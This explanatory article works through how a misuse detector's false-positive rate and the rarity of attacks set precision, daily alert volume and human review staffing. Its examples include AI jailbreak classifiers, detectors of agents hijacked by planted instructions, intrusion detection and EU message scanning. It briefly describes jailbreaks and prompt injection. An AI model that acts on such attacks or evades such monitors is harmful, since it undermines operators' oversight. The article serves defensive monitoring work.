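# False alarms at scale: from a detector's false-positive rate to human review workload

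## What does a false-positive rate leave out?

A misuse detector is a program that reads an online service's traffic and flags requests that look like attacks. AI chatbot providers use these detectors to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Computer security researchers have worked on a similar problem, intrusion detection, since about 1980, with log entries and network packets instead of prompts. In both fields, attacks are usually rare compared with harmless traffic, and no detector separates the two perfectly.

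Developers usually describe how a detector treats harmless traffic by its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags. Even a rate that sounds good, such as one in a thousand, doesn't show how much harmless traffic there is or how rare attacks are. Those two numbers largely determine how many false alerts arrive and what fraction of all alerts point to real attacks.

### From a score to an alert

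Most detectors give each request a score, and the operator picks a threshold. A request that scores above the threshold raises an alert, meaning one automatic flag on one request, whether or not a person reviews it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of picking the threshold for jailbreak detectors. The developer runs the detector on a sample of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 1%, score above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests.

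Every request then ends up in one of four cells:

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | true alert (true positive) | missed attack (false negative) |
| **Harmless request** | false alert (false positive) | correct pass (true negative) |

Four quantities come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by:

- The false-positive rate, f, is false alerts divided by all harmless requests.
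- The miss rate, m, is missed attacks divided by all attacks. The detection rate is 1 − m.
- The base rate, π, is attacks divided by all requests.
- Precision is true alerts divided by all alerts.

f and m are each calculated from a single row of the table. A developer can measure f on harmless prompts alone and m on attacks alone, and neither changes just because attacks become rarer. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, does change because it is calculated from a column, which combines both rows. Someone who opens an alert and wonders whether it is real needs to know the precision, which can't be calculated from f alone.

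### What an alert sets off

An operator can respond to an alert by blocking the request, logging it for later, sending it to a second, more careful automatic check, or giving it to a person to review. Only the last of these directly creates work for reviewers. Wrongly blocking a request is unfair to the user, but nobody has to review it unless the user complains.

Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks show how far apart these numbers can lie. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a two-stage system on the live traffic of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The first stage, a very cheap classifier that reads the model's own internal activations, escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second automatic classifier. The system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal. On ten million requests a day, those shares would come to 550,000 escalations and 5,000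 refusals, and neither step needs a human reader. (Cunningham and colleagues call the 0.05% a "flag rate". The more general meaning of flag rate is the share of all traffic that a detector flags, true and false alerts together, so at the first stage it was 5.5%.)

### Ten million requests a day

Take an invented service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, so π is 0.001%. Its detector has f = 0.1% and m = 10%. It wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand and catches nine attacks in ten. A day's traffic then looks like this, in round numbers:

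| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All requests | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 10,090 alerts, 90 are attacks, so precision is about 0.9%. A reviewer who opened every alert would find one attack in roughly every 112 alerts. The flag rate is 0.101%, almost the same as the false-positive rate f, because nearly everything the detector flags is harmless.

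Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, doesn't show any of this. The detector is right 99.9% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calls accuracy completely irrelevant to real security work because the number of correctly passed harmless events dominates the formula, and those events have no value to the defender.

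Erbacher also found that "false alarm rate" has no settled meaning in the intrusion-detection literature. Some papers divide false alerts by harmless events, which gives f. Others divide false alerts by all alerts, and a few put missed attacks in the numerator, although a missed attack raises no alarm. For the invented service, the first definition gives 0.1% and the second gives 99.1%, for the same detector on the same day. Anyone comparing two published rates has to check the denominators first.

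### Precision from Bayes' rule

The same result follows without counting requests. Pick a request at random. With probability π it is an attack, and the detector flags an attack with probability 1 − m, so the chance of drawing a flagged attack is (1 − m)π. With probability 1 − π the request is harmless, and the chance of drawing a flagged harmless request is f(1 − π). Precision is the first of these as a share of their sum, which is Bayes' rule:

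precision = (1 − m)π / [(1 − m)π + f(1 − π)]

For the invented service, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000009. The false-alert term is 0.001 × 0.99999, or about 0.001. Dividing 0.000009 by the sum of the two, 0.001009, gives 0.0089, the 0.9% from before.

It helps to rewrite the rule as odds, true alerts against false ones:

odds that an alert is real = [(1 − m) / f] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket depends on the detector and is 900 here, so an alert is strong evidence of an attack. The second bracket is the odds of an attack before any alert, which depend on the traffic and are 1 to 99,999 here. Because those odds are so low, the odds after an alert are still only about 1 to 111.

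People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alert by the detector's error rates and ignore how common real events are. In the standard medical example, a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick, because false positives far outnumber true positives.

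Even specialists can commit the base-rate fallacy, which here means overlooking how rare attacks are when judging a detector by its false-positive rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. With one attack for every hundred harmless events, it raises 100 false alerts for every 99 true ones. The study also surveyed researchers whose security papers it had reviewed. Of these, 49 replied, and 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in the field's publications.

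### Why false alarms limit an intrusion detector

Axelsson (1999) introduced the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. A fuller journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. Axelsson claimed that the false-positive rate, "contrary to what has previously been thought", is what limits the performance of an intrusion detector.

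Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It produces about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each a log entry of something a user or program did. Attackers attempt perhaps two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, an estimate Axelsson took from an earlier study of intrusions. Twenty records in a million therefore belong to an intrusion, so π is 0.00002. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

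With these numbers in Bayes' rule, the detection rate gets multiplied by 0.00002 and the false-positive rate by 0.99998. The detection rate cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect detector has a tiny numerator, and precision depends on whether f can be made just as tiny. Axelsson worked through several combinations:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
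| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | about 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Missing three intrusions in ten lowers the share of alarms that are real by eight percentage points, but raising the false-positive rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 lowers it to about 2% at most. If ten records count as one event, the installation has 100,000 events a day, so the higher rate produces 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones.

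Axelsson thought that even an officer who could in principle look at a hundred alarms would learn to ignore them all if almost all were false. This was a conjecture, because no experiments on it existed in computer security at the time, and Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. The arithmetic is correct either way, but the conclusion that such a detector is useless in practice depends on how people behave.

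Axelsson then compared the target of one in 100,000 with published test results. In the study that covered them, detectors that flagged anything statistically unusual missed the target by a factor of ten or more. A few others came close, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency. Axelsson considered it an open question whether their results would carry over to other networks.

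The same is true of the invented service. If its detector missed nothing, true alerts would rise from 90 to 100 a day, and precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the alerts to be real at the current miss rate, true and false alerts must be equal in number, which means f(1 − π) = (1 − m)π, so f has to fall to about 0.0009%. That is nine harmless requests flagged in a million, about 111 times fewer than now. As a rule of thumb, half the alerts are real only once f is about as small as the base rate.

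Missed attacks still matter. Axelsson also calculated the chance that an event without an alarm is harmless, and found it close to 100% whatever the detection rate. For the invented service, about one unflagged request in a million is an attack, and a detector that missed half of all attacks would raise that to only one in 200,000. These rates are low because attacks are rare, so they provide almost no information about m.

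### An unknown base rate

Bayes' rule needs a value for π, and operators seldom have one. Axelsson called the probabilities in the 1999 and 2000 calculations subjective and left their measurement to future work. The problem remains for newer systems. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision across a plausible range of base rates, because a single assumed value can mislead. For the invented service, with f and m held fixed, the range looks like this:

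| Attacks a day | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

Precision changes by a factor of a thousand while the number of false alerts barely changes. An operator who does not know the base rate can therefore still plan for the false alerts, since there will be about f times the traffic, but cannot know in advance how many real cases the reviewers will find.

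The dependence on π also explains why detectors look much better in tests than in use. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors for AI agents that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in the material the agent reads. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of the other sessions. On their test set, where about half the sessions were attacks, that gives a precision of about 80%. At an attack rate of 2%, the same detector's precision is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% it is 0.4%. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark of phishing websites, includes test sets with base rates from 5% down to 0.05%, and all four models tested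 did worse as phishing became rarer.

### A false-positive rate belongs to its traffic

A detector's false-positive rate f also depends on which harmless requests the developer measured, although Bayes' rule treats it as fixed. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, tested on four language models, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. At the invented service, the same ratios would mean 23,000 to 54,000 false alerts a day instead of 10,000.

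A developer can also overestimate the false alerts in everyday traffic by testing only on harmless sessions chosen to resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues included such sessions, and their detector flagged 39% of them, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 3.9% when the harmless traffic resembled attacks and 11.7% when it was ordinary.

### Requests that belong together

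Finally, the calculation treats every request as a separate draw, but a rate per request means little until someone defines what counts as one request. Axelsson calls this the "unit of analysis" problem. If a system produces a million audit records a day and each event spans ten records, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 gives 100 false alarms a day when applied per event and 1,000 when applied per record.

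Real requests are also grouped into conversations and accounts. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only attacks, all other accounts are harmless, and the detector's errors are independent from one request to the next. If an account sends two requests and both raise alerts, the factor of 900 applies twice. The chance that the account is hostile is 0.9% after the first alert and 89% after the second.

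The assumption of independence is doubtful. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions resemble attacks will set off the detector repeatedly for the same reason, so the second alert adds much less evidence than the first. The weight of several alerts from one account depends on how strongly the detector's mistakes cluster, which neither f nor m measures. Clustering also affects the workload, because a reviewer can read several alerts from one account as a single case.

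## How many alerts an hour and a day will a detector produce?

The workload starts with the volume of traffic. If a service receives N requests a day, its detector will on average raise

alerts per day = N[f(1 − π) + (1 − m)π]

The part in square brackets is the flag rate, which is 0.101% for the invented service. Its 10,090 alerts a day average about 420 an hour, or one every eight or nine seconds.

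When attacks are as rare as they are here, N × f is a good enough estimate of all alerts. The estimate is much too low once attacks become about as common as false alerts. With 10,000 attacks a day, the detector would raise 18,990 alerts, but the estimate would be 10,000.

The table gives false alerts per day, with the hourly average in brackets:

| f | 1 million requests a day | 10 million | 1 billion |
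|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 (417) | 100,000 (4,167) | 10,000,000 (416,667) |
| 0.1% | 1,000 (42) | 10,000 (417) | 1,000,000 (41,667) |
| 0.01% | 100 (4) | 1,000 (42) | 100,000 (4,167) |
| 0.001% | 10 (0.4) | 100 (4) | 10,000 (417) |

At least one AI service handles more messages than the last column covers. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing site's running guide, still listed that as OpenAI's latest official daily figure after August 2026, although weekly users had grown from 700 million to over a billion. The true volume is therefore probably higher. At 2.5 billion messages, an f of 0.1% would mean 2.5 million false alerts a day, or about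 104,000 an hour. That rate is an assumption and is not based on OpenAI's actual detectors.

Volume can also grow faster than detectors improve. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* reported that ChatGPT handled 1 billion queries a day in December 2024, so its traffic grew two and a half times in well under a year. An operator with that growth would have to cut its false-positive rate f by 60% over the same months to keep the number of false alerts level. Some of the growth comes from existing customers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

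### Requests, sessions and accounts

N and f have to use the same unit, whether the detector runs on every message, every reply, each step of an automated task or once per conversation.

The apparent workload can change a hundredfold depending on what counts as an alert. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, described the monitoring system at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. On a typical day it marked about 10,000 "notable behaviors" and raised about 100 alarms, and two to four of these events were actual security incidents. The system therefore produced about four alarms an hour, with a precision of 2% to 4%, or about 417 notable behaviors an hour, with a precision of 0.02% to 0.04%.

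On an AI service, a rate per request turns into a much higher rate per session. Suppose a harmless session contains k requests and the detector's errors are independent. The chance that it flags none of them is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − (1 − f)^k. At f = 0.1%:

| Requests in the session | Chance of at least one false alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
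| 200 | 18% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Few people send a chatbot 500 messages in one sitting, but an AI agent can easily make hundreds of requests to its language model in one session. The model works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next, and each step may be a separate request. If the operator stops a session at its first alert, a detector with f = 0.1% would interrupt about two in five harmless sessions of 500 requests. To interrupt only 0.1% of them, the detector would need an f of about 0.0002%, 500 times lower.

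Longer sessions produce more alerts only if they increase the total number of requests. Ten million harmless requests yield about 10,000 false alerts whether they come as 200,000 sessions of 50 requests or 20,000 sessions of 500. When a user replaces a 50-message chat with a 500-call agent run, that user's N rises tenfold, and the alerts rise with it.

Grouping alerts by session saves little work if the errors are independent. In the 200,000 sessions of 50 requests, the 10,000 false alerts would fall in about 9,800 different sessions, so a reviewer who treated each flagged session as one case would save about 2% of the work. If the errors are correlated, the number of flagged sessions can range from 200 to 10,000 a day. It is 200, or 0.1% of sessions, when the detector flags either every request in a session or none, and 10,000, or 5%, when no session contains more than one false alert. The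 expected number of alerts is 10,000 in both cases, because averages add whether or not the errors are independent. An operator who knows N and f precisely can therefore still be wrong about the number of cases by a factor of 50.

There is little published evidence on how strongly alerts cluster. EDRi's *Fact checking of top 9 claims on CSA Regulation* (2023) cites Meta's analysis of the child-exploitation content it detected in October and November 2020. About 90% of that content looked similar to content in earlier reports, and six videos made up half of what Meta reported. EDRi is a network of digital-rights groups that campaigns against scanning for such content, but the figures are Meta's own. They describe content that Meta reported as exploitative, so they don't measure false alerts. A harmless picture that many people share would probably cause repeated false alerts in the same way,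 and a reviewer who judged it once could close them all.

Grouping alerts by account also requires choosing how far back to look. Suppose the invented service has a million harmless accounts that each send ten requests a day. If errors are independent, about 1% of these accounts get a false alert on any one day. Over 30 days, each account sends 300 requests, and 26% of accounts get at least one false alert. Investigating every account with an alert in the past month would mean opening cases on about 259,000 harmless users. Requiring two alerts would lower that to about 37,000. Two alerts in 300 requests are far weaker evidence than the two alerts in two requests that made an account 89% likely to be hostile in the earlier calculation.

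### Why the hourly average misleads

The number of alerts will vary from hour to hour around the average of 420. Even if traffic were steady and every error independent, the count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the mean, or about 20 alerts. In that case, 95% of hours would bring between 380 and 460 alerts.

Real counts vary more, partly because traffic falls when people sleep. The same detector raises 840 alerts in the busiest hour if traffic is then twice the average, and 105 in the quietest hour if traffic is a quarter of the average.

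Retries also add alerts, because many programs automatically resend a request that fails. Suppose one in five wrongly flagged requests comes from a program that tries five more times after a refusal. Each of those 2,000 requests then produces six alerts, and the daily total of false alerts rises from 10,000 to 20,000, even though the number of people whose harmless requests were flagged hasn't changed.

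A single customer can have a larger effect than all of this. If a customer's harmless script processes 20,000 documents in four hours using a prompt template that scores above the threshold, it adds 5,000 alerts an hour to the usual 420. Reviewers would see one extra case if the system groups alerts by account, or 20,000 if it queues each alert separately.

If alerts arrive in independent bunches of c, the variance of the hourly count is c times the mean, instead of equal to it. With bunches of 20, the standard deviation rises from 20 to about 92, and the 95% range widens to 240–600 alerts an hour. Operators can roughly estimate the bunch size from their own logs by allowing for the daily cycle, then dividing the variance by the mean.

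Retries and scripts cause temporary bursts, but a product release can change f permanently. This is because f is an average of the rates on different kinds of traffic, weighted by their shares. Suppose the service adds a feature for uploading documents, these uploads become 5% of harmless requests, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of them. Then f rises from 0.1% to 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or 0.195%. False alerts nearly double, although the detector and 95% of the traffic are unchanged. A new detector version or threshold can cause a jump as large within minutes of its release.

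Someone may also cause false alerts on purpose. In July 2023 more than 300 scientists signed an open letter against an EU proposal to scan private messages (reprinted in full in Constanze, *Chatkontrolle ist der falsche Weg*). They pointed out that an attacker can alter a legal picture so that a scanner matches it to a known illegal one, and that large numbers of such pictures would divert investigators from real cases. An operator who expects such attacks would learn little about the number of alerts on the worst day from an average over quiet weeks.

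A staffing plan needs the distribution of cases per hour, including the busiest hours. The time needed to clear a burst of cases depends on how many reviewers are on duty.

### Measuring a very small false-positive rate

Before launch, a developer has no live alerts to count and has to estimate the false-positive rate, f, from a sample of harmless requests. Even if the detector flags none of them, f could be above zero. The chance that it flags none of n independent harmless requests is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on f. If f were higher, the detector would have had less than a 5% chance of flagging none of the requests.

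| Harmless samples, none flagged | 95% upper bound on f | False alerts a day still possible at 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

To support a claim that f is at most 0.01%, a developer thus needs about 30,000 harmless samples with no false alerts. At that rate, the invented service could still produce up to 1,000 false alerts a day. For half of the service's alerts to be real, f would have to be about 0.0009%, and showing that would take about 330,000 harmless samples with no false alerts. Any false alerts in the test raise the upper bound on f. Three in 30,000 samples give a best estimate of 0.01%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.026%, or 2,600 false alerts a day.

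The samples also have to be independent, which is often doubtful. Suppose the 30,000 requests come from 600 conversations of 50 requests each, and the detector tends to flag a whole conversation or none of it. The developer then has closer to 600 independent samples than 30,000. With 600, the bound rises to 0.5%, which would allow 50,000 false alerts a day.

The share of mislabelled samples can easily exceed the false-positive rate f being measured. Suppose the true f is 0.01%, but one in every thousand samples labelled harmless is really an attack. Among 30,000 samples, the detector raises three false alerts and correctly flags 27 of the 30 hidden attacks. The developer counts all 30 alerts as false and reports an f of 0.1%, ten times the true rate. Rechecking only the flagged samples can make the reported rate too low. If the reviewer recognises the 27 attacks but also mistakes two of the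 three false alerts for attacks, the reported rate falls to a third of the true one.

Whether an alert is a false alarm can depend on what the operator is looking for. According to EDRi, Meta estimated that in a sample of 150 accounts it had reported over child-abuse material, 75% of the users did not intend to harm a child and had shared the material for other reasons, such as outrage or a bad joke. If the operator wanted to find dangerous people, most of these alerts would be false alarms, even though the detector had correctly identified illegal images.

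A large, well-labelled sample can still come from traffic unlike what the detector will see in use. McHugh, whom Roden quotes, criticised the data in early intrusion-detection tests. He wanted developers to establish how a false-alarm rate on artificial data relates to the rate on natural data before relying on the artificial one. The problem persists in the jailbreak detectors of Tehabsim and colleagues, which flagged real users' prompts at several times the intended rate. Figures from police work are equally hard to transfer. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* cites internal research at ZAC NRW, a German cybercrime unit, in which classifiers wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of the harmless items in seized material. The researchers had tuned these classifiers to miss as little as possible, and the police had seized the material because they already suspected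 its owners. Applying the 5% rate to everybody's holiday photographs would mean using it on different traffic and for a threshold with a different purpose.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by running the detector on live traffic without acting on its alerts, and counting them. False alerts can't outnumber all alerts, so when attacks are rare the flag rate is in effect an upper bound on f, and nobody has to label any requests. At the invented service, one day of counting would give a flag rate of 0.101% from ten million requests. This bound is close to f only because nearly all the alerts are false, and it holds only for that day's mix of traffic.

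### Scanning private messages in the EU

The July 2023 letter is part of a long public argument that depends largely on these quantities. The European Commission had proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material, both known and new, and for grooming, in which an adult builds contact with a child to abuse them.

The scientists who signed the letter predicted "millions of errors every day" from scanning the EU messages of a single provider, and hundreds of millions from scanning billions of items. They didn't state a false-positive rate, but hundreds of millions of errors in billions of items implies an f between 1% and 10%, or even higher. In its *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, asked what the estimate was based on, since the scientists had themselves complained that nobody had openly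 evaluated the detectors. The question was fair, because N × f can't be calculated without knowing f.

In a second letter, in May 2024, the scientists assumed about 140 billion WhatsApp messages a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and warned of millions of false alarms daily, according to Global Village Space's *Controversial EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material*. Multiplying the two figures gives 140 million false alarms a day if a detector examines every message, or 1.4 million if only one message in a hundred contains something to scan. The total therefore depends as much on the share of messages the law would cover as on the error rate.

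The dispute over grooming detection arose from applying the false-alarm rate to the wrong number of messages. Computer Weekly's *Proposals for scanning encrypted messages should be cut from Online Safety Bill* describes a Commission paper that allowed for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The Commission applied this rate to one million grooming messages and got 100,000 false alarms, which it considered manageable. Anderson and Gilbert, in a University of Cambridge paper, objected that the detector would have to scan all 10 billion text messages sent in Europe each day, so a 10% rate would produce one billion false alarms a day.

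Anderson and Gilbert are right if the 10% is a false-positive rate. The Commission's result would be about right if the 10% is the share of alerts that are false, which is the other common meaning of "false alarm rate". Its 100,000 false alerts in 10 billion messages is a false-positive rate f of 0.001%, if both counts are daily. An f of 10% would produce 10,000 times as many false alerts.

Supporters of the law also claimed much lower error rates. In Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023), the children's charity put the error rate of PhotoDNA, a tool that matches pictures against known abuse images, at an estimated 1 in 50 billion. For new material it wrote that AI had already reached "a threshold of 99.9%". Applied to the same 10 billion messages, the competing rates give:

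| False-positive rate | Origin of the rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Commission's figure, as Anderson and Gilbert read it | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | Scientists' second letter | 10 million |
| 0.001% | Commission's figure, read as a share of alerts | 100,000 |
| 1 in 50 billion | PhotoDNA, according to Terre des Hommes | 0.2 |

Terre des Hommes didn't define the 99.9%. If it means that the detector correctly passes 99.9% of harmless items, then f is 0.1%, the same rate as in the scientists' second letter. The two sides would then disagree only about whether the result is acceptable.

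The 1 in 50 billion figure applies only to matching known images and depends on how close a match must be. These tools compare perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that change only slightly when somebody edits the picture. Researchers at Imperial College London found that small edits can defeat the matching, and that accepting looser matches to catch edited copies would wrongly flag over a billion images a day. *Proposed mechanisms to detect illegal content can be easily evaded, study finds* describes this as one false positive in every three detections. Taken literally, that would mean about two billion correct detections a day, so the figure is more likely one in three of all images scanned.

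Supporters also replied that the detectors would scan far less traffic than the critics assumed. ECLAG, a coalition of child-rights groups, wrote in *Myth Busting & Facts on the proposed Regulation on Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) that scanning would need a court order and would cover only a high-risk part of a service for a limited time. This answers the objection about volume if courts keep the orders narrow. ECLAG also wrote that companies can set their thresholds extremely high. That would lower f, but the detector would miss more abuse. In a worked example from heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, a detector that finds 80% of abusive messages raises over 200 false alerts for each one it finds, and cutting its detection rate to 40% still leaves 75 false alerts for each.

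ECLAG and Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible, also relied on checks after the alert. Trained analysts would look at flagged content, and a new EU Centre would act as a filter so that no false positives reached the police, as Johansson wrote in the European Commission's *EUvsChildSexualAbuse* (2023). Such checks determine who has to open the alerts and may protect innocent users from a police investigation, but they don't reduce the number of alerts.

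Johansson's strongest evidence was that companies had been scanning voluntarily for more than ten years. In 2022 this led to 1.5 million reports concerning the EU, or about 4,100 a day, far below the millions of errors in the scientists' letter. But companies could discard obvious mistakes before reporting, so the number of alerts can't be inferred from the number of reports. The scientists also expected the new law to take away that choice. Troncoso and Preneel (2023), in *Commissioner Johansson's response to scientists' online privacy concerns goes after straw men*, added that no existing technology could reliably detect new material or grooming, so success with known images proved little about detecting either. Reports that passed through the existing system still contained errors. According to EDRi, 11% of the 4,192 reports that the US clearing house NCMEC referred to the Irish police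 in 2020 were clearly not abuse material.

Later drafts dropped some of the tasks with the least certain error rates. The August 2024 draft made detecting new material and grooming optional for the time being. In a further letter, reprinted in Reuter's *Wissenschaft schlägt wegen neuem Chatkontrolle-Vorschlag Alarm*, the scientists wrote that they still expected a very large number of false positives from scanning every image in every messaging service. In July 2025 another draft limited scanning to images and web addresses, and nearly 500 researchers objected again (Help Net Security, *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*). In November 2025 the member states' governments settled on a position without mandatory scanning (Dataconomy, *EU Council drops CSAM scanning mandate for tech firms*, 2025).

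Years of voluntary scanning could in principle have supplied a measured f. The temporary law that permits this scanning requires the European Commission to report the numbers and ratios of false positives, but gives companies no template for their data. The companies submitted different kinds of information, and the Commission found that their figures were not necessarily comparable.

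## How many reviewers are needed, and what happens when there are too few?

Suppose the invented service turns each of its 10,090 daily alerts into a separate case, and a reviewer takes 3 minutes on average to open a case, read it and decide. Reviewing a day's cases would then take about 504 hours.

Cases also arrive at night and at weekends, so it helps to convert the hours into an offered load, the average number of reviewers that the cases keep busy. The offered load is 420.4 cases per hour × 0.05 hours per case = 21.0, equivalent to 21 people reviewing around the clock.

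It has to employ far more than 21 reviewers. Breaks, meetings and training take up part of an eight-hour shift. If six productive hours remain, the work fills 84 shifts a day, or about 589 a week. If each employee works five shifts a week, that takes 118 employees. If each is also away for 15% of working days, the number rises to 139.

The answer changes in proportion to the time per case:

| Time per case | Hours of work a day | Offered load | Employees before leave |
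|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 42 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 30 seconds | 84 | 3.5 | 20 |
| 3 minutes | 504 | 21.0 | 118 |
| 20 minutes | 3,363 | 140.1 | 785 |

### How long a case takes

Operators publish very little about review times. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe the human review system at Facebook, where they worked, but say only that a job can take from a few seconds to many minutes. They add that the average is hard to measure because reviewers are inactive for parts of the day. One estimate therefore takes the time a case is on the screen and subtracts periods without mouse or keyboard activity.

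Human reviewers can read only a small fraction of Facebook's posts. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. A reviewer with 130 productive hours a month would have about a tenth of a second for each post. At 3 minutes a case, the whole workforce could read 39 million posts a month, or 0.065% of the total.

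In computer security, figures for the time spent reviewing an alert range from 15 seconds to more than 10 minutes. Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs*, use 15 seconds per alert in a simulation of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. They took their inputs from earlier papers and conversations with such teams. The 15 seconds cover only the first step, deciding whether an alert is innocuous or significant. A different team can then spend several hours working out what to do about a significant alert.

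*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) gives a typical range of 1 to 5 minutes per alert, but this is not a measurement. The longest times come from a questionnaire in *SherAgent* (2026), a study of a tool that investigates alerts automatically. Half of the ten security practitioners who answered said the tool saved them more than 10 minutes, so an investigation without it must have taken longer than that. The respondents all worked in one operations centre and gave their estimates from memory.

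Many published figures also measure elapsed time instead of work. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones, including the mean time from an alert to the start of its analysis and the mean time from start to finish. If an analyst takes an hour's lunch partway through an alert, its start-to-finish time grows by an hour, but the workload doesn't change.

Casoria and colleagues calculate labour separately for each level of severity, and operators have good reason to do the same. If seven out of eight cases take 30 seconds and the eighth takes 20 minutes, the average is just under 3 minutes, but the long cases take up 85% of the reviewers' time. Speeding up the short cases could therefore save at most 15% of that time.

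### From offered load to waiting time

With an offered load of 21.0, 21 reviewers aren't enough. Cases arrive irregularly, and a reviewer who has nothing to do in a quiet minute can't use that minute for the cases that arrive later. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the number of extra people needed for a given wait. It starts from these quantities:

- The arrival rate, λ, is 420.4 cases an hour.
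- The service rate, μ, is the number of cases one reviewer finishes in an hour, here 20.
- The number of reviewers on duty is c, so together they can finish cμ cases an hour.
- Utilisation is λ / cμ, the share of the reviewers' time that the cases take up.

At a utilisation of 100% or more, the backlog keeps growing. Twenty-one reviewers can finish 10,080 cases a day, ten fewer than arrive, so the smallest team that can keep up is 22.

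The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out the waiting times for telephone exchanges. Write a for the offered load, λ / μ. The Erlang C formula gives the chance that an arriving case finds every reviewer busy:

P(wait) = A / (S + A)

where A = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a), and S is the sum of a^k / k! for k from 0 to c − 1. In this model, the terms of S stand for the states in which at least one reviewer is free, and A stands for all the states in which none is. The average wait, counting cases that don't wait at all, is then

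average wait = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

The denominator is the team's spare capacity in cases per hour. With 22 reviewers, P(wait) is 0.77 and the spare capacity is 440 − 420.4 = 19.6, so the average wait is 0.039 hours, or 2 minutes 22 seconds. With 26 reviewers, P(wait) falls to 0.22, the spare capacity rises to 99.6, and the average wait is 8 seconds.

| Reviewers on duty | Employees before leave | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Average wait | Average number waiting |
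|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 124 | 96% | 77% | 2 min 22 s | 17 |
| 24 | 135 | 88% | 43% | 26 s | 3 |
| 26 | 146 | 81% | 22% | 8 s | 1 |

The last column comes from Little's law, which holds for any stable queue, whatever the order in which people take the cases:

average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

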